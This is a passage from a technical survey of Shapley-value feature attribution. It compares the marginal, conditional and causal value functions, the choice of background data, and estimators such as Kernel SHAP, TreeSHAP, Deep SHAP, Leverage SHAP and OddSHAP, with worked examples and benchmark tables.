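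Experiments have not settled the matter, because each side has scored the methods against its own definition, which favors methods built to estimate that quantity. Aas and colleagues computed the "true" values with the conditional rule and found that, for a linear model with three features, Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but took the marginal value, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, as the truth and found the marginal method more accurate.

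### Estimating the conditional rule

The conditional rule requires a separate conditional distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that only the empty and full coalitions need no estimate.

One obvious way to remove a feature is to average the model's output over the training cases that match the values of the remaining features. This gives misleading attributions when values rarely repeat, as Sundararajan and Najmi showed with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but matching also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Every value had become unique, so any single feature was enough to identify the patient, and whichever feature was added first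 got all the credit. Counting near matches instead made the attributions depend on the definition of "near".

Aas and colleagues propose four estimators:

- Treat all the features as jointly normal, which gives the conditional distributions by formula.
- Keep each feature's own distribution and use the normal model only for the dependence between them.
- Weight the training cases by how close they are to the input on the present features.
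- Use closeness for coalitions of up to three features and one of the normal models for larger ones.

Weighting by closeness worked well for small coalitions but did worse than the normal models for larger ones, since few cases are close on many features at once. The result also depends on a bandwidth that sets how fast the weights fall with distance. A narrow bandwidth uses only a few cases, and a very wide one counts every case equally, which brings back the marginal rule. When Aas and colleagues explained a mortgage-default model with 28 variables, where nobody knows the true conditional values, their combined method and Kernel SHAP gave completely different explanations.

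Later work introduced new estimators, including the pretrained models for tables in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, but all of them must approximate a distribution that is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues point out that any error in the estimate passes directly into the attributions.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that neither rule is right in general. They call the marginal rule "true to the model" and the conditional rule "true to the data".

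Their example for the marginal rule is a bank that has to tell applicants why it turned them down. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by attribution under each rule. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, since moving a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Still, the test shows the problem with the alternative, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use, even though an applicant gains nothing by changing them.

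One experiment tested the conditional rule on gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because conditional attributions gave the dropped genes a share of the credit. However, marginal attributions did about as well with elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution rule.

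Chen and colleagues also think the conditional rule could help detect bias. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people without using body mass index as an input, and the conditional attributions still credited that feature because it correlates with others such as waist circumference. In the same way, the attributions might reveal that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that the lender left out. Chen and colleagues concede that an analysis of correlations could find such stand-ins too. An auditor who saw only the conditional attributions couldn't tell a model that uses the sensitive feature from one that uses a stand-in, whereas the marginal rule gives zero to a feature that the model doesn't use.

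### Following causes in the world

The marginal rule treats features as if a change in one never affected another, and the conditional rule treats every correlation alike. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose using what is known about causes. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

which looks like Janzing's, but $do$ now refers to a change in the world. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, while setting the temperature leaves the season as it was.

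In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Suppose it adds 20 rentals per degree and the yearly average is 10°C. It then predicts 60 rentals above average for any day at 13°C. Winter days here average 5°C and autumn days 15°C.

| Rule | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
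| Marginal | 0 | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| Causal, all orders | −50 | +110 | +50 | +10 |
| Causal, season always first | −100 | +160 | +100 | −40 |

The marginal rule gives both days the same explanation, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. If the season always comes first, it gets full credit for the usual temperature, and the temperature gets credit only for the difference from it. This is close to how a person might explain the two days, but it violates symmetry. Heskes and colleagues note that the attributions can then change abruptly merely because the analyst declares that one of two unrelated features comes first. In their example, the two attributions change from a quarter each to zero and a half.

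For these two days, the conditional rule gives the same numbers as the causal rule over all orders. The rules give different numbers if the model uses the cause and ignores the effect, such as a hotel model that uses the season but not the temperature. Changing the temperature would not change the season, so the causal rule gives temperature no credit, but the conditional rule still gives it some because temperature carries information about the season.

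More generally, Rozenfeld found that with two features, the conditional attribution is the average of two fixed-order causal attributions, one assuming the first feature causes the second and one assuming the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule wrongly treats correlation as causation. This is a good reason not to read conditional attributions as causal effects, but it doesn't bear on Aas and colleagues' question of what each feature reveals.

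The causal rule requires some knowledge of what causes what, which many analysts lack. Kumar and colleagues consider the rule's sensitivity to this knowledge a significant limitation. Rozenfeld answers that an analyst who states no causal assumptions still makes them implicitly.

### The choice of background data

After choosing a rule, the analyst also has to choose the reference cases, or background data. In a linear model under the marginal rule, only each feature's average over these cases affects its attribution. Suppose a risk score falls by 0.2 points for every extra $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. That income adds 2 points of risk if the reference cases are all applicants, who average $50,000, but subtracts 1 point if they are declined applicants, who average $35,000.

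For the patient with a sickness score of 2, fever and cough each get an attribution of +1 relative to healthy people and −0.5 relative to an average patient, and other backgrounds can give other values. The two symptoms are interchangeable in each of the backgrounds below, so each symptom gets half the difference between 2 and the base value.

| Background | Base value | Attribution to each symptom |
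|---|---|---|
| Healthy people only | 0 | +1 |
| Half with neither symptom, half with both | 1 | +0.5 |
| All four kinds of patient equally common | 3 | −0.5 |
| Half with fever only, half with cough only | 5 | −1.5 |

Each row corresponds to a different question, and Sundararajan and Najmi treat this as useful flexibility. For a declined loan applicant, who can't become younger, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then never changes when it joins a coalition, so all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. But they acknowledge that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no single one is compelling. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the population average and, for images, a blurred copy.

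The attributions also depend on how the software draws from the background. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1). If the software copies whole rows, the base value is 0.5 and the attributions add up to 0.5. If it draws each column separately, as quantitative input influence does, half the combinations it draws are impossible, the base value falls to 0.25 and the attributions add up to 0.75. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to show that the two procedures differ.

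Lee and colleagues keep the marginal rule but discard fills that break known constraints. In their loan example, age determines a second column, life stage. Kernel SHAP explained the rejection of a 35-year-old partly by combining that age with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old. It ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of +0.2299. When fills had to match life stage to age, the attribution for life stage was exactly zero and age ranked first. Both calculations used every background row and every coalition, so sampling error did not cause the change.

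## How Shapley attributions are computed

The Shapley formula uses the value function for every coalition, and $M$ features form $2^M$ coalitions. If each value takes a thousandth of a second to compute, 20 features take 17 minutes and 30 features take 12 days. Under the marginal rule, each value is an average over background cases, so with 100 background cases, 30 features take more than three years. In practice, people either estimate the attributions from a sample of coalitions or use an algorithm built for one kind of model.

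### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders. Permutation sampling draws a random order, switches the features on one at a time and attributes to each the resulting change in output. Once the values of the empty and full coalitions are known, each order of $M$ features requires computing $M-1$ more coalition values and gives one contribution for every feature.

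In any order, the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so the estimates do too, however few orders are sampled. The individual estimates can still be far from the correct values. The sickness score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both, so a single order gives fever either 5 or −3, when the correct value is 1. Two random orders are the same half the time, and averaging them then gives the same wrong value.

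Running each order in reverse as well removes that risk here, because the average of 5 and −3 is 1. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that one order and its reverse give the exact attributions whenever no interaction involves more than two features. With larger interactions, the attributions can be wrong. For the model that outputs 12 only if a patient has three particular symptoms, one order and its reverse give 6 to the first symptom in the order, 0 to the second and 6 to the third, when the exact attribution is 4 for each.

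### Kernel SHAP

In permutation sampling, each value of $v$ helps to estimate at most two attributions: that of the feature that has just joined and that of the next one. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every value for every feature. It treats the attributions as the coefficients of a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, and minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(|S|)\,\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)} .$$

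The weight $\pi$ would be infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression has to match both exactly. This means that $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and that all the terms must sum to the prediction. When the regression includes every coalition, its feature coefficients are the Shapley values.

For the sickness score, $M=2$ and each single symptom has a weight of 1/2. The constraints are $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=2$. Substituting $\phi_2=2-\phi_1$ leaves

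$$\tfrac12(5-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(3+\phi_1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\phi_1=1$, so $\phi_2=1$ as well. This surrogate is exact for a patient with both symptoms and for a healthy person, but gives 1 instead of 5 to a patient with only one symptom.

With three features, all the weights are 1/3. They first differ with four features, where coalitions of one, two and three features have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The table compares these weights with LIME's default weights for a text of four words.

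| Words kept | LIME's weight | Kernel SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | must match exactly |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | must match exactly |

LIME gives a copy of the text steadily less weight as it loses words. Kernel SHAP's weighting is symmetric, so a copy with one word left gets the same weight as a copy with one word missing. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Kernel SHAP also drops LIME's complexity penalty, which would move the solution away from the Shapley values.

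When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP samples them with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling values for similar accuracy, while LIME's attributions could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

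Mayer and Wüthrich showed that, for large samples, the sampling error is approximately normal and falls with the square root of the number of coalitions drawn, so halving it takes four times as many. Their formula for the size of the error closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates in a test with four features, even with only 256 draws per estimate. An analyst could use it to put error bars on attributions.

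### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees and sums of trees that needs no sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the value function it uses. The input travels down the tree, and at each split on a present feature it takes the branch that matches the input's value for that feature. If the feature is absent, it takes both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way.

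Model A, one of the two trees that showed the Saabas method to be inconsistent, splits on fever first and outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the expected output for a patient with both is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known and 80 when both are known, because each unknown symptom halves the chance of reaching the only non-zero leaf.

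Computing $v$ this way for every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP handles all the coalitions in one walk through the tree:

1. For each feature on the path, it records the share that passes when the feature is absent (here 1/2) and when it is present (1 if the input satisfies the split, otherwise 0).
2. It keeps a running total for each coalition size, which records how much of the coalitions of that size gets this far. A step called EXTEND updates these totals at every split.
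3. If the path splits on the same feature twice, a step called UNWIND, which *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) describes, removes the earlier entry first.
4. At the leaf, it unwinds one feature at a time to find the weighted share that the other features let through. It multiplies this by the difference between the feature's own two shares and by the leaf's output, and adds the result to the feature's attribution.

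The only other feature besides fever is cough. Cough contributes a factor of 1/2 in the half of the orders where fever is added first, and a factor of 1 in the rest, for an average of 3/4. Adding fever raises its own factor from 1/2 to 1, so its attribution is 3/4 × 1/2 × 80 = 30. Cough's attribution is also 30.

The shortcut works because only the features on a leaf's path affect whether the input reaches it. For $M$ features and $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and a depth of $D$, the running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, compared with $TLM2^M$ for the direct method. With 100 trees of 16 leaves, a depth of 4 and 20 features, that is about 26,000 steps instead of 34 billion, ignoring constant factors. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the $D^2$ factor to $D$.

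TreeSHAP's results are exact only for its own value function, which is not the true conditional expectation. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) argues that no modified version of the algorithm could compute exact conditional attributions in polynomial time. TreeSHAP's results can differ greatly from the exact conditional attributions when features are correlated. Suppose the tree is the same as before and, out of 100 patients, 45 have both symptoms, 45 have neither, 5 have only a fever and 5 have only a cough.

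| | TreeSHAP's default | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither known | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| $v$ with fever only | 72 | 72 | 40 |
| $v$ with cough only | 40 | 72 | 40 |
| $v$ with both | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Attribution to fever | 38 | 22 | 22 |
| Attribution to cough | 6 | 22 | 22 |

The two symptoms are interchangeable in both the model's output and the data. Fever gets 38 and cough 6 only because the tree splits on fever first, and an equivalent tree that split on cough first would reverse the numbers. When cough is known and fever is not, the algorithm gives each fever branch a weight of one half, although 90% of patients with a cough also have a fever.

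Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP can use the marginal rule, with a reference dataset, instead of its default. This option is better for comparing its attributions with Kernel SHAP's, since the default computes a different quantity.

### Deep SHAP

For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT's backward rules. A network consists of many simple components, and the Shapley values of each are easy to compute. Deep SHAP divides these values by the distance between the component's input and its average, which gives a multiplier. It then passes the multipliers back from the output, combining them as the chain rule combines derivatives:

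$$m_i=\sum_j m_{i\to j}\,m_{j\to \text{output}}, \qquad \phi_i\approx m_i\,\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\big).$$

Here $m_{i\to j}$ is the multiplier from input $i$ to component $j$.

Suppose a network computes $h=2x_1+x_2-1$ and outputs $h$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The reference input is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (1, 1). From the reference to the input, $h$ rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and the output rises by 2, from 0 to 2, so the multiplier from $h$ to the output is 2/3. The multipliers from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $h$ are 2 and 1. Each input rises by 1, so its attribution is its multiplier times 2/3, which is 1.33 for $x_1$ and 0.67 for $x_2$.

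The exact Shapley values for this reference are 1.5 and 0.5. Deep SHAP's values also add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Deep SHAP replaces the bend at zero with a straight line of slope 2/3 for every coalition, even though switching on $x_2$ alone leaves the output at 0. The approximation is fast because it needs only a backward pass through the network, but users cannot make it more accurate by running the model more times, as they could with a sampling method.

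### Where exact calculation is possible

Whether Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly depends on the value function as well as the model. For a linear model, they have a simple formula under the marginal rule, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* shows that computing them under the conditional rule is intractable for some data distributions, even for linear and logistic regression. For the baseline and marginal rules, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of model, even when the data come from a hidden Markov model, which generates sequences with dependent entries.

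The difficulty of computing exact attributions also depends on the type of output. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), exact attributions take polynomial time when such a model predicts a number, provided its expected values are easy to compute. They are intractable when it predicts a class, probably because a classifier compares the sum with a threshold, so whether one feature changes the class depends on all the others.

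### Choosing which coalitions to draw

For other models, the aim is to estimate the attributions as accurately as possible from a fixed number of coalitions. In this literature, each evaluation of $v$ usually counts as one model call, although it takes more than one if $v$ averages over background cases.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how Kernel SHAP draws coalitions. In regression, a data point's leverage score measures how much it can influence the fit. They proved that a coalition's score depends only on its size $s$ and, with $M$ features, equals $1/\binom{M}{s}$. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 15 features, coalitions of one or fourteen features make up about a third of the draws in Kernel SHAP and a seventh in Leverage SHAP.

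Leverage SHAP's regression is guaranteed, with high probability, to fit almost as well as the regression over all $2^M$ coalitions, using a number of calls roughly proportional to $M\log M$. The error in the attributions also depends on how far the value function is from a sum of separate effects, so strong interactions weaken the guarantee. Nobody had proved a comparable result for Kernel SHAP when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, but later work did.

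The methods were tested on tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes the true attributions. The error below is the squared error divided by the sum of the squared true attributions, measured with ten calls per feature.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP as in the SHAP software | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES (health) | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
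| Communities (crime) | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On the crime data, the typical error is about 34% of the size of the attributions with basic Kernel SHAP, 15% with the SHAP software's version and 12% with Leverage SHAP. Most of the reduction comes from improvements already in the SHAP software. One of these is paired sampling, which also evaluates the complement of every coalition drawn. In Musco and Witter's tests, it cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

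### Why pairs help

For years nobody had a general explanation for the success of paired sampling. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found one by splitting the value function into two parts. With $S^c$ for the complement of $S$,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

| Symptoms | Sickness score | Odd part | Even part |
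|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the odd part, each symptom always adds 1, which is its Shapley value. In the even part, a symptom adds 4 if it comes first and subtracts 4 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. The same cancellation happens in every value function, because a feature's effect on the even part when it joins one coalition is the exact opposite of its effect when it joins the coalition of all the remaining features. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the odd part. With paired sampling, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part can't distort the attributions.

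Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) had already proved a special case in *PolySHAP*. PolySHAP adds terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features to Kernel SHAP's regression, then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members, just as the Shapley value splits the sickness score's −8 points between the two symptoms. The method converges to the true Shapley values whichever groups it includes. But with paired sampling, adding all the pairs gives exactly the same attributions as ordinary Kernel SHAP, so any improvement has to come from triples.

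Including every triple of features takes many calls, because PolySHAP needs more calls than it has terms and a model with 101 features has 166,650 triples. In tests on 15 value functions with up to 20,000 calls, including triples gave the best results on several small tables. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a few triples, and the gains were modest.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues avoid most of this computation with OddSHAP, which includes only selected groups with an odd number of features. It first fits boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the sampled coalitions to find the groups that matter, then runs the regression on those groups. Like PolySHAP, it converges to the true values. The regression needs at least ten calls per feature; with fewer, OddSHAP returns the attributions of the boosted trees.

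### Replacing the model with a proxy

The boosted trees in OddSHAP are an example of a proxy, a model that imitates the value function and whose own Shapley values are easy to compute. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, made such a proxy the centre of their method, Regression MSR. They fit a function $f$ to the sampled coalitions, usually with boosted trees, and use the linearity of Shapley values:

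$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f).$$

They compute the first term exactly and estimate the second, which corrects for the proxy's error, from sampled coalitions. If the proxy is good, $v-f$ is small, and so is the error in estimating the second term. The estimates are unbiased when the coalitions used for this correction are separate from those used to fit the proxy. Without the correction, the attributions would describe the proxy, and more model calls would not necessarily bring them to the right values.

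With 40 calls per feature, the version with boosted trees had an average relative error of 0.00014 over eight datasets, compared with 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for Kernel SHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. With few calls, the boosted-tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP because there was too little data to fit the trees. On the datasets with 30 or more features, the black box was a random forest, which probably made it easier for trees to approximate.

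Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that the main error of all these estimators has the same form. It depends on which coalitions the method samples and on the gap between $v$ and a simpler function, which may be implicit. In Kernel SHAP, this function is linear. The formula holds when the number of calls grows somewhat faster than the number of features. Their estimator, EASE, sets both the sampling rule and the simpler function to minimise this error.

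Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared the main estimators at roughly 100 calls per feature. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's.

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 tokens) | Photographs (16 patches) | House prices (15 features) | Cancer (30 features) | Crime (101 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 16 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
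| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.0009 | 1.25 | – |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but its largest gains were on the three tabular datasets, where the model being explained was a set of boosted trees. On the reviews and photographs, where the model was a neural network, OddSHAP reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of only two or three, and Regression MSR did slightly better. A competing method that ignores all interactions among five or more features beat OddSHAP on the cancer data but had about 35 times OddSHAP's error on the reviews. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found that interactions among that many features are negligible in the tree models but not in the networks. An estimator's accuracy on tree models is therefore weak evidence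 of its accuracy on a language model.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extended proxies to interactions between features. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues found that the correction usually helps for single features but can worsen estimates for larger groups, because its variance grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the group. They recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

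### Differences between runs

Two runs of an accurate estimator can disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one confident loan refusal twice, using the same model and applicant. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

Such differences can come from the sampled coalitions, the background data or, if someone retrains the model, the training run. Hwang and colleagues compared retraining with rerunning the explainer on four tabular datasets. They used five random seeds for each and 100 background cases. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each).

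The study did not fully separate the effects of sampling coalitions and sampling background cases, because the software's seed did not control the sampling of coalitions. But in three of the datasets, the 8 or 10 features form at most 1,024 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP could use all of them. Its reruns on those three must have differed because of the background cases, so a better way of drawing coalitions, such as Leverage SHAP, would not have helped. The loan refusal came from the fourth dataset, German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, so both kinds of sampling may have contributed to that disagreement.

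Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000 in the example of the linear risk score that falls by 0.2 points for every extra $1,000 of income. The average income of 100 random background cases typically differs from the true average by $3,000, which shifts every applicant's attribution for income by 0.6 points. With 1,000 cases the shift is about 0.2 points, but the calculation takes ten times as long. Even with 100 cases, explaining 9,000 predictions on one of the large datasets took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

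Summarising the background by K-means cluster centres made the runs more alike. However, the explanations could then differ sharply from those computed with the full training data, because the summary is a different background. How stable SHAP appeared also depended on the measure used, since the distance between two lists of attributions could be small even when the top-ranked feature had changed. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single run's output as one draw from a distribution. For a lender that has to state its main reasons for a refusal, this means checking whether those reasons stay the same in a rerun.

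### Words and image patches

In language models, the features are usually tokens (words or pieces of words) or phrases, and each coalition requires a run of the model. Exact calculation takes little compute if the analyst chooses only a few phrases. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explained how FinBERT, a language model for financial text, scored a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter. The score was 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a neutral baseline sentence scored −0.04. They switched three phrases between the two sentences, which gives only eight coalitions. The attributions were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two scores.

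Longer inputs need sampling, and images can make inputs much longer because one picture can take up more than a thousand tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kernel SHAP can need thousands of runs to explain one answer from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The paper's alternative, Seq2SHAP, runs the vision-language model on many coalitions for a set of training examples, estimates the attributions with Kernel SHAP and trains a small network to predict those estimates. Explaining a new answer then takes two runs of the vision-language model and one of the small network, which is 187 times faster than Kernel SHAP.

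They used the attributions to measure how much a model relies on the text alone when it answers. For example, a model may say that a banana is yellow when the picture shows a banana of another colour. Their value function measures how close the model's answer is to the one it would give without the image, so a token gets a positive attribution if it moves the answer closer to that one. They combined the average attributions of the text and image tokens into one score per answer and tested nine models on a benchmark for this bias. Accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15% for the tenth with the highest.

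This is a strong result for a score computed without correct answers, though the benchmark favours the score if the answer suggested by the text is usually wrong, as in the banana example. The benchmark also tests averages over many tokens, which can be accurate even when the attributions of single tokens are not. Seq2SHAP learns from noisy Kernel SHAP estimates and does not run the model on new coalitions for the input it explains, so a user who doubts one token's attribution would have to check it by sampling.

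## Broader frameworks that unify attribution methods

Lundberg and Lee grouped six methods by the form of their output, a sum with one term per feature. Later frameworks group methods by how they probe the model, whether by removing features from its input, fitting a simple function near one input, or splitting the model into separate effects. These frameworks cover many methods outside SHAP's class and help explain why two methods can give different attributions for the same prediction.

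### Removing features

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 methods work by removing groups of features and observing what changes. Three choices define such a method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's effect. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

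| Method | How it removes a feature | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for images | Substitutes a default, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Draws a value from a different box | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear fit |
| SHAP as defined | Conditional rule | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal rule | One prediction | Shapley value |
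| SAGE | Conditional rule | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal rule | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing one feature |

SAGE and the permutation test give global explanations. A feature that changes predictions without making them more accurate can have large attributions under Kernel SHAP but a value near zero under SAGE.

LIME's linear fit can produce several of the other summaries. Covert and colleagues proved that, without the penalty for complexity, the weights on the altered copies determine which summary LIME's coefficients equal. The table applies their result to the sickness score (0 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both) and to the model that outputs 12 only if a patient has three particular symptoms.

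| Copies that count | What the coefficients equal | Sickness score | Three-symptom model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full input and copies missing one feature | Effect of removing one feature | −3 | 12 |
| The empty input and copies with one feature | Effect of adding one feature to nothing | +5 | 0 |
| All copies equally | Banzhaf value | +1 | 3 |
| All copies, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley value | +1 | 4 |

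LIME's coefficient of +1 for the sickness score under equal weights was therefore a Banzhaf value.

Covert and colleagues also argue for the conditional rule. If a model estimates a probability, one can read $v(S)$ as its estimate when only the features in $S$ are known. The average of the estimates one might reach by learning more features should then equal the estimate one started with. The marginal rule can violate this requirement. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. With nothing known, the marginal rule gives 0.5. With the first feature known, it gives 0.5 if that feature is 1 and 0 if it is 0, so the average is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

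They proved that, for a given distribution of the data, only the conditional rule avoids such contradictions. The baseline rule avoids them only if one assumes every case has the baseline values. This is a good argument when $v(S)$ means a prediction from partial information, but it doesn't apply to the interpretation of Janzing and colleagues, who take $v(S)$ to be the result of setting some inputs by hand.

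### Fitting a simple function near the input

Removal covers few of the methods that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought four of them into one class with LIME, Kernel SHAP and two others. All eight choose a linear function $g$ that imitates the black box $f$ around the input $x_0$:

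$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $Z$ is the distribution of these changes and defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ is the loss. Only the neighbourhood and the loss vary between methods.

| Method | How it changes the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
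| Vanilla gradients | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches features off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |

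A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the linear function that best matches the gradients of $f$ has a slope equal to their average. SmoothGrad computes this average over noisy copies of the input.

The choice of neighbourhood affects the attribution even for a model with a single feature. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, the vanilla gradient is 6, the rate at which the output rises at that point, and gradient × input is 18. If the reference value is 0, integrated gradients, occlusion and Kernel SHAP all give 9, the total rise in the output between $x=0$ and $x=3$.

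Han and colleagues proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f,G)$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple function can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x).$$

However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$. By definition, every simple function has a loss of at least $d(f,G)$ at some input, so its largest loss is at least that large in any neighbourhood containing that input.

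For the sickness score, $d(f,G)$ is 2 points if the loss is the absolute error and the surrogate has an intercept. The best linear surrogate spreads its error evenly over the four combinations of symptoms. LIME's fit with equal weights does this and is off by 2 points on each combination. With a very narrow kernel, the fit is exact for patients with one or two symptoms but gives a healthy person a score of 8 instead of 0.

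The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood with the large loss may lie far from any input the user cares about, and if the black box is itself linear, $d(f,G)$ is zero and the theorem is trivial. It also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good for a particular purpose. In practice, searching for the best explanation makes sense only after the user has decided which changes to the input matter. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, without assumptions about how simple or robust the model is, common local explanations are uninformative about it.

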